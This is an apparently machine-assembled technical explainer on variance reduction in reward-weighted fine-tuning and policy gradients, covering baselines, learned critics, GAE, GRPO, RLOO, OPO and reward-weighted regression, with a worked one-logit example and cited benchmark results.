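# Variance reduction in reward-weighted fine-tuning and its relation to policy gradient methods

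## Reward-weighted fine-tuning, policy gradients and variance: the basic terms

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a generative model, in most current work a language model, on sampled outputs that each have a numerical reward. It uses the training code of ordinary supervised learning but gives more weight to outputs with higher rewards. Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the model's parameters along the gradient of the average reward, the direction in which it increases fastest. When the samples are drawn from the current model, the first gradient step of reward-weighted fine-tuning is a policy gradient step, but later steps on the same samples generally are not.

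Reward-weighted fine-tuning and policy gradient methods both estimate a gradient from a limited number of samples, so the estimate is noisy. Since the 1980s researchers have developed ways to reduce this noise, such as subtracting an average from the reward or training a second network to predict the reward. Some of these methods also change the quantity that training maximises, which is easy to miss. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that the choice of weights determines the objective in several popular algorithms for training language models with right-or-wrong rewards. Designers usually justify those weights as variance reduction.

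### Policies, rewards and the supervised loss

A policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y for a prompt x. The model's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine these probabilities. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so log π(y|x) is a sum of token log-probabilities. A reward r(x, y) is a numerical score for the output. In training on mathematics problems, it is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The sampling policy μ is whatever produced the outputs in the training set, which may be the current model, an older copy of it or a human author.

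Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with reference outputs and minimises the average of −log π(y|x), the negative log-likelihood. Each example therefore moves the parameters along ∇ log π(y|x), the gradient of the log-probability of its output. This gradient is called the score, and it is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, not a rating of y. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the supervised gradient with the policy gradient. The score appears in both, but the supervised gradient averages it over expert demonstrations, while the policy gradient averages reward times score over the model's own outputs.

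Reward-weighted fine-tuning puts the reward into the supervised loss:

L(θ) = −E over y from μ of [ r(x, y) log π(y|x) ]

where E stands for an average. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, trained models this way to ask clarifying questions in conversation, and needed only a modified version of a standard supervised trainer. The user's replies drop out of their gradient, because the probability of a reply does not depend on θ. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out: every reward is 1, and μ is fixed and has nothing to do with the model. Filtering, where the trainer keeps good outputs and discards the rest, is the case of weights 1 and 0.

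### The REINFORCE gradient

For one prompt, the expected reward is J(θ) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), with the sum running over all outputs. The reward is usually a black box with no derivative to follow, such as an answer checker, and there are far too many outputs to enumerate. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 gets round both problems with a rule from first-year calculus. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so the gradient of π equals π times the score. Then:

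∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x)

= Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)

= E over y from π of [ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The last line is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling outputs from the current model, multiplying each output's reward by its score, and averaging the results.

The first line moves the gradient inside the sum, which is not always valid. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where it fails. If x is uniform between 0 and θ, the mean of x has gradient 1/2, but the formula gives −1/2 because the range of possible outcomes depends on θ. A language model that gives every token positive probability, whatever its parameters, does not have this problem.

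The negative gradient of the reward-weighted loss is the average over μ of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x). It equals ∇J if the samples come from the current model (μ = π) and the software treats the weight as a constant when differentiating the loss. The second condition matters when the weights depend on the model, since differentiating through them would add a further term. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) states the usual convention, which is to compute the coefficients at the current parameters and freeze them for the backward pass. The resulting loss is a surrogate, meaning a function with the right gradient but not necessarily the right value.

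With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers contribute nothing, and REINFORCE becomes supervised training on the correct ones. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, derives this and concludes that the two updates have the same direction. Their step sizes differ because the supervised loss in that derivation divides by the number of correct answers, while a plain REINFORCE average divides by the number of all answers. The ratio of the two step sizes changes from batch to batch, and the section on rejection sampling shows why this can matter.

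### One prompt, one logit

The smallest possible example has one prompt and one parameter, a logit θ. The sigmoid function turns this real number into the model's success rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the probability that the model answers correctly. A θ of about −1.39 gives p = 0.2. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

For a sigmoid the score of a right answer is 1 − p = 0.8 and the score of a wrong one is −p = −0.2. The expected REINFORCE gradient is

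0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 × (−0.2) = 0.16

and differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same number, since J = p and the derivative of p is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on fresh samples has the identical sum, term by term. The values of the two functions have little to do with each other, though: the expected reward is 0.2 and the reward-weighted loss is 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.32.

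The scores average to zero: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. This is true for any policy when the samples are drawn from that policy. Weaver and Tao (2001) give a one-line proof in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The average score is Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

If every answer earned the same reward, the expected gradient would be zero, however large the reward. Mohamed and colleagues show that the expected gradient equals the covariance between reward and score, so it depends only on differences in reward. If a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one earns 9, the expected gradient in the example is 0.2 × 10 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 9 × 0.2 = 1.6 − 1.44, which is 0.16 again.

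### Where the equality ends

The expected supervised gradient equals the gradient of expected reward only until the first update. Suppose the trainer takes a step of size 1 along the expected gradient, so that θ rises by 0.16 and p goes from 0.2 to about 0.227. The stored samples came from the original model, so they still contain right answers at the old rate of 0.2. The expected supervised gradient is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.227), or about 0.155, while the gradient of expected reward is 0.227 × (1 − 0.227), or about 0.175. By the time p reaches 0.5, the two gradients are 0.10 and 0.25.

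In this example the supervised gradient is only too small, but it can also point the wrong way. With rewards of 10 and 9 and the same stale samples, it equals 2 − 9.2p, which matches the true gradient at p = 0.2 but turns negative once p exceeds 0.217, while the true gradient stays positive. Adding 9 to both rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged on fresh samples, but on stale samples it can reverse the gradient's sign. The section on reward-weighted regression covers where such training settles.

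Samples are on-policy if they come from the current model, μ = π, and off-policy if they come from anything else. Strictly on-policy training takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate new outputs after every update. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) lists this among the reasons why practitioners routinely run policy gradients off-policy, along with stores of old samples and distributed systems whose generators lag behind the trainer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that one to four gradient steps per batch is common. Even a single step may not be strictly on-policy, since some mismatch between the generating and the training policy is inevitable in practical language-model systems, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026).

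The standard correction is to multiply by the importance ratio, π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which turns an average over μ into an average over π. After the first update in the example, the ratio for a right answer is 0.227/0.2, about 1.13, and multiplying 0.155 by it restores 0.175. Replacing log π with π/μ builds the ratio into the loss. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares these two surrogates and finds that their gradients agree at the parameters that generated the samples and generally differ elsewhere. In the one-logit example, the ratio version has the correct gradient, p(1 − p), at every value of p.

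The correction can add a lot of variance because the ratio for a whole answer is a product over its tokens. If an update raised the probability of each token by one per cent, an answer of a thousand tokens would have a ratio of about 21,000. Mohamed and colleagues show that, in general, as the number of factors grows, the ratio for a typical sample shrinks towards zero while the average ratio stays at 1, so a few rare samples account for nearly all the total weight. Reward-weighted fine-tuning leaves the ratio out, which is a large part of its appeal.

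How much harm the omission does is less settled than one might expect. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter from its teaching material on policy optimization, warns that after the first step the loss has no further connection to performance, and that driving it down on a fixed batch will usually make the policy worse. Mukherjee and colleagues prove something kinder. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, any non-negative reward satisfies

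E over π of [ r ] ≥ E over μ of [ r (1 + log(π/μ)) ]

and the right-hand side is the reward-weighted objective plus a constant. The two sides touch when π = μ. In the example with rewards 1 and 0, the left side is p and the right side is 0.2 × (1 + log(p/0.2)). Both are 0.2 at the start, with the same slope, and at p = 0.5 the bound has fallen behind, at 0.38. So a policy that beats μ on the supervised objective also beats μ on expected reward, even though the supervised gradient is no longer the gradient of that reward.

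The two statements are compatible. The proof requires non-negative rewards and an exact average over μ. A real batch is only a small sample from μ, and a large network can fit the sample in ways that do not generalise to new outputs. Many policy gradient weights are also negative. A negative weight reverses the inequality and lets the optimiser lower the loss without limit by making the penalised output ever less likely. OpenAI's warning fits that setting better than it fits a large dataset with rewards between 0 and 1.

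### Bias, variance and the quantities used to reduce it

An estimator is a rule that turns random samples into a guess at a fixed quantity, here a gradient. Its bias is the gap between its average and the true value. In the example, the supervised gradient after the first update has a bias of about −0.02, which more samples from the same old model would not remove. An estimator's variance is the average squared distance of its guesses from their mean. A single fresh sample in the example gives 0.8 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.16, the variance is 0.1024 and the typical error is 0.32, twice the gradient being estimated.

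Averaging K independent samples divides the variance by K, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes in its comparison of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. The typical error falls more slowly, and reducing it to a tenth of the gradient would take 400 samples for this one prompt. Reducing variance is useful in practice because, as Mohamed and colleagues explain, a less noisy gradient permits larger steps and so faster training. They prefer unbiased estimators because these allow guarantees of convergence, but accept that a biased one is sometimes useful if handled with care.

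Three further quantities recur in attempts to do better than brute averaging:

- A baseline b is a number that the trainer subtracts from the reward before multiplying by the score. It may depend on the prompt, or on the tokens so far, but not on the output (or next token) it helps to judge.
- The value function V gives the expected future reward from a state under a given policy. For a language model the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and V is often the estimate of a separate network, the critic. At the start of the example V = 0.2.
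- The advantage measures how much better an output or action is than the policy's average from the same state. In the example it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for a right answer and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for a wrong one. These happen to equal the scores, a coincidence of the sigmoid and the 0/1 rewards.

### Changing the noise or changing the objective

If we subtract the baseline of 0.2 from the reward in the example, a right answer gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a wrong one gives (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. The average is still 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Subtracting the baseline is an expectation-preserving change, meaning that it changes the noise in the gradient estimator but not the average. The next section calculates how much the noise changes.

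Dividing the reward by the success rate changes the objective, because the expected gradient becomes 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, which is the gradient of log p instead of p. With one prompt, this only makes the step longer in the same direction. If we add a second prompt, with its own logit, that the model already answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, both prompts have a gradient of 0.16 under expected reward. After the division, the difficult prompt has a gradient of 0.8 and the easy one 0.2, so training will favour the difficult prompt where the two compete for the same parameters.

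Such a change may still be a good idea. Davis and Recht observe that a policy flexible enough to answer every question correctly maximises all of these functions at once, and that when there are many questions, it is hard to predict how the choice of function will matter in practice. But the change alters what is being optimised, and someone who believes they are only reducing noise has made it by accident. The following sections therefore check whether each method's baseline, value function or normalisation leaves the expected update unchanged. The answer can depend on where the samples came from, as the example with rewards of 10 and 9 showed, so a method that reuses its data needs to be checked twice.

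## REINFORCE: baselines and value functions when every update uses fresh samples

Subtracting 0.2 from every reward in the one-logit example left the expected gradient at 0.16. Any other baseline would have done the same, for any policy, as long as the samples come from the current model. The proof needs only the fact that the scores average to zero:

E over y from π of [ (r − b) ∇ log π ]

= ∇J − b × E over y from π of [ ∇ log π ]

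= ∇J − b × 0 = ∇J

The baseline factors out of the average because it is the same for every output to a given prompt, though it can differ between prompts. For a language model, the score is a sum of token scores, and each token can have its own baseline that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Given those earlier tokens, the next token's score averages to zero over the vocabulary, so the same argument applies to each token.

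The argument fails if the baseline b depends on the sampled output y. Then b(y) must stay inside the expectation, and the subtracted term is the gradient of the expected value of b. For example, subtracting a penalty for long answers means that training maximizes expected reward minus expected penalty, which may be sensible but changes the objective.

### The baseline with the least variance

For one parameter with score s, the variance of a single-sample estimate is

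Var(b) = E[ (r − b)² s² ] − (E[ r s ])²

The subtracted term is the squared expected gradient, which no baseline changes. What remains is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[ r s² ] / E[ s² ]

The best baseline is therefore an average of the rewards, with each output weighted by its squared score, s². With many parameters, s² becomes the squared length of the score vector. Weaver and Tao derive a condition of this form for sequential problems and use it to recover Peter Dayan's 1990 result for problems with two possible outputs. Dayan's formula multiplies each output's reward by the probability of the other output and adds the results. In the example, that gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, four times the mean reward.

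| Baseline | Estimate from a right answer | Estimate from a wrong answer | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1024 |
| 0.2 (mean reward) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.8 (optimal) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.2304 |

With the optimal baseline, every sample gives the true gradient. This is possible only because the example has two outputs and one parameter; with a real network, some noise would remain. A badly chosen baseline can be worse than none: a baseline of 2 leaves the average gradient unchanged but more than doubles the variance.

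The mean reward can also be a bad baseline. When this one-logit model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, the optimal baseline is 0.2 and the mean reward is 0.8. The variance of the gradient estimate is 0.0064 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the mean reward, nine times as much. For this model, the mean reward gives a higher variance than no baseline whenever the success rate is above two thirds.

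The average reward still became the usual baseline. Weaver and Tao trace this choice to a 1984 proposal by Richard Sutton. They show that in a task that never ends, with an estimator that discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. When they tried a range of constants on a three-state system, the best was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very near the average at γ = 0.99. A language model that receives one reward for answering one prompt is much closer to Dayan's case, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the average reward to be optimal there.

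### Baselines from several answers to one prompt

A trainer does not know the success rate is 0.2, but can estimate it by sampling M answers to the same prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for an answer is the mean reward of the other M − 1 answers. Since the model samples the answers independently, this baseline does not depend on the answer it is used for, and the expected gradient is exactly ∇J. REINFORCE with this baseline is called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out).

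It is simpler to subtract the mean of the whole group, including the answer's own reward. That breaks the rule about independence, but the damage is easy to calculate:

r_i − (mean of all M) = (1 − 1/M) × (r_i − mean of the other M − 1)

Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the expected gradient keeps its direction. With four answers the factor is 0.75, and the example's expected gradient falls from 0.16 to 0.12. A higher learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient if every prompt has the same number of answers. If some prompts have 4 answers and others 16, the factors are 0.75 and about 0.94, so the prompts with more answers gain a little influence. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, subtracts the whole-group mean and also divides by the group's standard deviation. The division is a separate change, covered in the section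 on GRPO.

Estimating the baseline from so few answers adds noise. With four answers in the example, the variance of the averaged gradient is 0.0256 without a baseline, 0.0144 with the true mean of 0.2, and 0.0187 with the leave-one-out mean. In about 41 per cent of groups of four, all the answers have the same reward, nearly always because all are wrong, and the leave-one-out update is zero.

### Rewards to come and their conditional expectation

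The estimator so far multiplies every token's score by the whole reward. If a task gives rewards at several points in the sequence, a token cannot affect the rewards that came before it. Those earlier rewards times the token's score average to zero, so they add only noise. The trainer can drop them and keep the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token onwards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that this halves the reward noise on average if the rewards are spread evenly over the sequence. It does not help with a mathematics problem that has one reward at the end, because every token's reward-to-go is then the whole reward.

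A larger reduction in variance comes from replacing the reward-to-go with its expected value given the tokens so far. This too leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging in one. Suppose each answer in the example consists of a method and a calculation. The model picks the right method with probability 0.4 and then calculates correctly half the time, while the wrong method always fails. The overall success rate is still 0.2.

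The value function is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the right method and 0 after the wrong one. Choosing the right method therefore has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the calculation then fails, that step has an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The two add up to −0.2, the advantage of the whole answer. A trainer who uses only whole-answer rewards would apply −0.2 to both steps, and so penalise a good choice of method for a later error.

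Those undeserved penalties cancel on average, but they make the gradient noisy. Suppose the choice of method has its own logit, and the update uses either the whole-answer reward or that reward's conditional expectation given the method. The logit's expected gradient is 0.12 in both cases. With a baseline of 0.2, the variance of a single sample is 0.0384 using the whole-answer reward and 0.0024, a sixteenth as much, using the conditional expectation. In reinforcement learning, the problem of deciding which step earned the reward is called credit assignment.

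### Learned critics and generalised advantage estimation

All of this assumes that the trainer knows the value function. In practice, a critic estimates it, and the effect of the critic's errors depends on how the trainer uses the critic.

A critic used only as a baseline cannot bias the gradient, however wrong it is, because its estimate at a given point depends only on the earlier tokens. Bootstrapping, which uses the critic's estimates in place of rewards the trainer would otherwise have observed, can bias it. If the critic in the example rates the right method at 0.1 and the wrong one at 0.3, the expected gradient for the method becomes 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.048, while the true value is +0.12. Training would teach the model to choose the wrong method, and more samples would make it do so more reliably.

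Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) lets the trainer choose how far to rely on the critic. It starts from the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where s_t now stands for the state before token t and r_t for the reward at that token. (Language-model trainers usually leave out discounting, and so does this formula.) The advantage estimate is then

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

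with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the observed reward-to-go minus V(s_t), which gives the exact expected gradient for any critic. At λ = 0 the estimate is δ_t alone and depends entirely on the critic's view of the next state. Values in between usually have less variance than λ = 1 but inherit some of the critic's bias.

The subtracted V(s_t) in this formula does not bias the policy gradient, because it drops out of the average. Whenever λ is below 1, the formula also contains the values of later states, and errors in those do not drop out. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) claims that any value function can be used in the formula without biasing the gradient, but its derivation shows only that V(s_t) drops out.

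For long answers, λ below 1 can remove the reward almost entirely from the estimate. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) points out that with the common setting of λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a coefficient of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the critic. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they receive any reward.

### Is variance reduction the reason baselines work?

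The usual explanation for baselines is that they reduce variance and so speed up learning. There is good evidence that this is incomplete.

In the example with rewards of 10 and 9, the expected gradient is still 0.16. At a step size of 1 with no baseline, a single wrong answer changes the logit by 9 × (−0.2) = −1.8, which lowers the success rate from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent. The next sample then has about a 96 per cent chance of being wrong and lowering the success rate further. With the mean reward of 9.2 as the baseline, a wrong answer instead raises the logit by 0.04.

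The missing baseline increases the variance here, but it also makes almost any sampled output more likely simply because the model sampled it, and this determines what the model samples next. Variance does not measure this effect, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They separated it from variance by using the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε, which give exactly the same variance because variance is quadratic in b.

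They compared such pairs on a bandit, a problem in which each action gives an immediate reward. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy favoured the worst. With the baseline half a unit below the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. With it half a unit above, all 15 found the best action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the wrong action.

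Chung and colleagues also prove that, for some three-action bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy permanently, while a higher-variance baseline leads to the optimal policy with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can be lower than the second-best reward, and sampling the second-best action then makes that action more likely. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards raises the probability of the best action at every step, whichever action the model samples.

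These results are for the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a policy with one logit per action, it divides the update by the probability of the sampled action, so sampling a rare action causes a very large step. By contrast, Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary REINFORCE converges to the best action in probability on a two-action bandit, though in their experiments a negative baseline could keep it near the wrong action for a long time.

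Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, analyze how a value baseline affects the natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, the method has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal action. With the true value function as the baseline, it converges to the best policy with probability 1, and the gap in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so reduced variance cannot explain the difference.

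They explain that the baseline makes the updates less aggressive. If the model keeps sampling one bad action without a baseline, that action's logit grows in proportion to t, and the probability of sampling any other action falls exponentially, fast enough that the model may never sample one. With a value baseline, the bad action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy concentrates on it, because the policy's average reward approaches that action's reward. The logit then grows only like log t, and the probability of sampling another action falls no faster than 1/t, which is just slow enough to guarantee that the model eventually samples one.

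Convergence can take a long time. In a simulation by Mei and colleagues with 20 actions, a policy that started with 88 per cent of its probability on the second-best action took about eight million updates to escape. The theorem also assumes that the trainer knows the true values and uses them to set the step size when rewards are noisy. Its guarantee is for an ideal baseline and does not extend to a learned critic or the mean of eight answers.

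Older measurements by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) are consistent with this. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* examined the critics of agents that controlled simulated robots. On a walking task, the critic fitted its training targets well, but its predictions of actual returns were off by about 50 per cent. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 state-action pairs, gradient estimates were only a little more consistent with the critic than without a baseline, and much more consistent with a near-exact value function. Yet agents trained without a baseline received almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the critic. Ilyas and colleagues did not explain this gap. Committal behaviour is a plausible cause, but small reductions in noise could also add up over thousands of updates, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

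### Critics in language-model training

The best-controlled test of a critic in a language model is *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). It starts from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic and limits how far each batch can move the policy, and replaces the critic with direct estimates of value. At each reasoning step, the current model writes nine fresh continuations, and the value is the fraction that reach the right answer. These estimates are noisy but unbiased. Everything else is unchanged, including settings tuned for ordinary PPO.

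The new version had the highest test accuracy of all the methods compared, including RLOO and GRPO, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Each update took up to five times as long as in ordinary PPO for the small model and twice as long for the larger one. It still passed PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the larger one.

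To find out what was wrong with the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed reference values from 256 continuations per step. The 7-billion-parameter model's critic came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65 per cent of the time, against 70 to 90 per cent for the direct estimates. It also performed near chance at picking the best of five possible next steps for most of training. A standard diagnostic had not revealed the problem, since the critics explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns. A critic can do that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which helps little in judging individual steps.

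Yuan and colleagues found a worse failure with long answers. PPO with the usual settings scored 5.6 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its answers became shorter as soon as training began. They traced this to initialising the critic from a reward model, which had been trained to score complete answers and so rated unfinished ones too low. The estimated value therefore rose spuriously along each answer, which inflated the advantages of early tokens the most. They raised the score to 49.0 by training the critic on a fixed policy before the main run and by using λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy.

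This failure shows the difference between using a critic only as a baseline and also using it to estimate returns. If the policy had also used λ = 1, the critic's errors would have added noise but no bias, whereas at λ = 0.95 they largely replaced the reward.

VAPO builds on the repaired critic and sets λ to 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length of the answer and α is a chosen constant. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, over 10 points higher than DAPO, a method without a critic, scored from the same base model. But VAPO also changed the clipping rule, added a supervised loss on correct answers and sampled answers in groups, so the comparison shows that a system with a critic can be very competitive, but not how much of the gain came from the critic. Training a critic on observed returns, the λ = 1 target, is not enough to make it evaluate individual steps well, because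 the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues found inadequate were already trained this way.

### Optimal baselines in language-model training

The exact optimal baseline needs the squared length of every answer's gradient, and computing these separately takes too much computation for a large model. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called OPO and assume that token gradients are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. The squared length of an answer's gradient is then proportional to its number of tokens, and the optimal baseline becomes a length-weighted mean of the rewards. For a right answer of 1,000 tokens with reward 1 and a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens with reward 0, this baseline is 0.25, while the ordinary mean is 0.5.

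The weighted-mean baseline includes each answer's own reward, which scales that answer's expected gradient by 1 − w_i/W, where w_i is the answer's weight and W is the group's total weight. Long answers have larger weights, so they lose more of their gradient than short ones. This slightly changes the expected direction of the update as well as its size. The bias shrinks as the group grows, and a leave-one-out baseline would remove it.

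Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on fresh samples, with eight answers per prompt. OPO scored 68.5 to GRPO's 68.0 on AIME 2024, 50.0 to 50.2 on AIME 2025, and 95.3 to 95.1 on MATH-500, an easier benchmark. These differences are small, and the baseline was not the only difference between the methods, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. In a separate experiment, they compared GRPO with one update per batch to GRPO with two, where the second update used slightly stale samples. The strictly on-policy version scored about two points higher on each AIME set, although the stale version also had clipping and a small entropy term.

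Li and colleagues dispute the length assumption. They measured answers of equal length with very different gradient sizes, and within a group the longer answers could have the smaller gradients. Their substitute uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. If π is the model's distribution over the next token, the squared gradient with respect to the logits is

1 − 2π(chosen token) + Σ π(v)²

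with the sum running over all tokens v in the vocabulary. This is near zero for a token that the model was sure of. To treat it as a stand-in for the full gradient, they assume that the rest of the network passes gradients through evenly. They then add it up from the start of the answer to each token and use the running total to weight the rewards, which gives every position a baseline of its own.

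The table shows the best scores each method reached in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on fresh samples, with 16 answers per prompt.

| Method | Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean, then division by standard deviation | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | Leave-one-out mean | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| OPO | Length-weighted mean | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
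| Optimal global | Weighted by estimated gradient size of the answer | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Optimal token | Weighted by running gradient size, per token | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

The token baseline came first on every benchmark, whether or not the model could run Python code while reasoning. Li and colleagues report that it trained as well with 4 answers per prompt as with 32, using about two thirds fewer tokens. With the other baselines, the gradient norm eventually surged and performance collapsed, which suggests that much of the token baseline's advantage comes from being able to train for longer.

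The results in the middle of the table are harder to explain by variance alone. OPO uses the length approximation that Li and colleagues reject, yet it beats the global baseline with their better approximation on three of the four benchmarks. Peak scores are noisy, so this may mean nothing. But changing the baseline also changes which answers get positive weights, as in the bandits of Chung and colleagues. Training language models with pairs of baselines at equal distances above and below the optimum would help separate this effect from that of variance.

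### One supervised step per fresh batch

Everything in this section also applies to reward-weighted fine-tuning that takes a single gradient step on each fresh batch. The trainer replaces the weight r in the supervised loss with r − b, or with an advantage estimate for each token, and treats this new weight as a constant when differentiating. The resulting gradient is the policy gradient estimate with that baseline or critic, so it has the same mean and variance.

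The supervised code must accept negative weights. With a baseline of 0.2, a wrong answer has a weight of −0.2, and the update makes that answer less likely. Some trainers divide the loss by the sum of the weights. This fails when the group mean is subtracted, because the weights in each group then sum to zero. Dividing by the number of answers instead avoids the problem.

Setting negative weights to zero changes the objective. With the success rate p as the baseline, right answers keep a weight of 1 − p and wrong ones get a weight of 0. The expected gradient in the one-logit model is then (1 − p) times the gradient of p, so training maximizes p − p²/2 instead of p. Prompts with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a gradient of 0.16 under expected reward, but after truncation their gradients are 0.128 and 0.032. A trainer who needs non-negative weights can instead add a constant to all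 of them, which keeps the expected gradient but usually adds some noise. Adding a constant is safe only for the first step on a batch, as in the example of stale samples with rewards of 10 and 9.

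## Reward-weighted regression: fitting the model fully to weighted samples, then sampling again

REINFORCE discards its samples after one gradient step. Reward-weighted regression keeps them and trains on the same batch until the weighted supervised loss stops falling. Each round has two parts:

1. Sample outputs from the current model μ and record their rewards.
2. Fit a new model π by maximising E over y from μ of [ r log π ], then use it as μ in the next round.

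Most of the gradient steps in a round are therefore not policy gradient steps, but the method can still guarantee an increase in expected reward. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and that does not use gradient ascent. They showed that, under some circumstances, it is certain to raise the expected reward even if it changes the parameters a lot. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between computing a target distribution and refitting the model to it.

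Peters and Schaal (2007) developed reward-weighted regression for robots, which cannot safely try out random policies, in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. For problems where each action earns an immediate reward, they wanted a method that learns without dangerous jumps. According to *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* by Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), other researchers later extended the method to tasks with many steps.

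### The lower bound

The guarantee comes from the bound that Mukherjee and colleagues proved. To derive it, set u = π/μ in u ≥ 1 + log u, multiply both sides by μr, and sum over outputs:

J(π) = Σ μ r (π/μ) ≥ Σ μ r (1 + log(π/μ)) = B(π)

As before, r must not be negative, and B is the reward-weighted objective plus a constant. The first equality also assumes that μ assigns nonzero probability to every output that π can produce.

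B equals J at π = μ and never rises above it, so the two functions have the same slope there. This explains geometrically why the first gradient step is a policy gradient step. Away from μ, the gap for each output is μr(u − 1 − log u), which grows slowly at first. The gap is about 0.5 per cent of the output's contribution to J(μ) if the fit raises its probability by 10 per cent, and 31 per cent if the fit doubles its probability.

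Any policy that scores higher than μ on the supervised objective also has a higher expected reward, so the guarantee holds whether the trainer completes the fit or stops early. In the one-logit example with rewards of 1 and 0, a full fit raises the success rate p from 0.2 to 1. The bound guarantees an expected reward of only 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or about 0.52, so it can be very loose.

The guarantee for the new policy is relative to μ, the model that produced the samples, which may no longer be the current model. If the current model is already better than μ, fitting it further to the old samples can make it worse.

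### What a full fit produces

Divide each μr by their sum, J(μ), to get a probability distribution

q(y) = μ(y) r(y) / J(μ)

The reward-weighted objective is then J(μ) times the average of log π under q. That average is largest when π = q, so a full fit makes π equal to q if the model is flexible enough to represent it. This multiplies each output's old probability by its reward and normalises the result.

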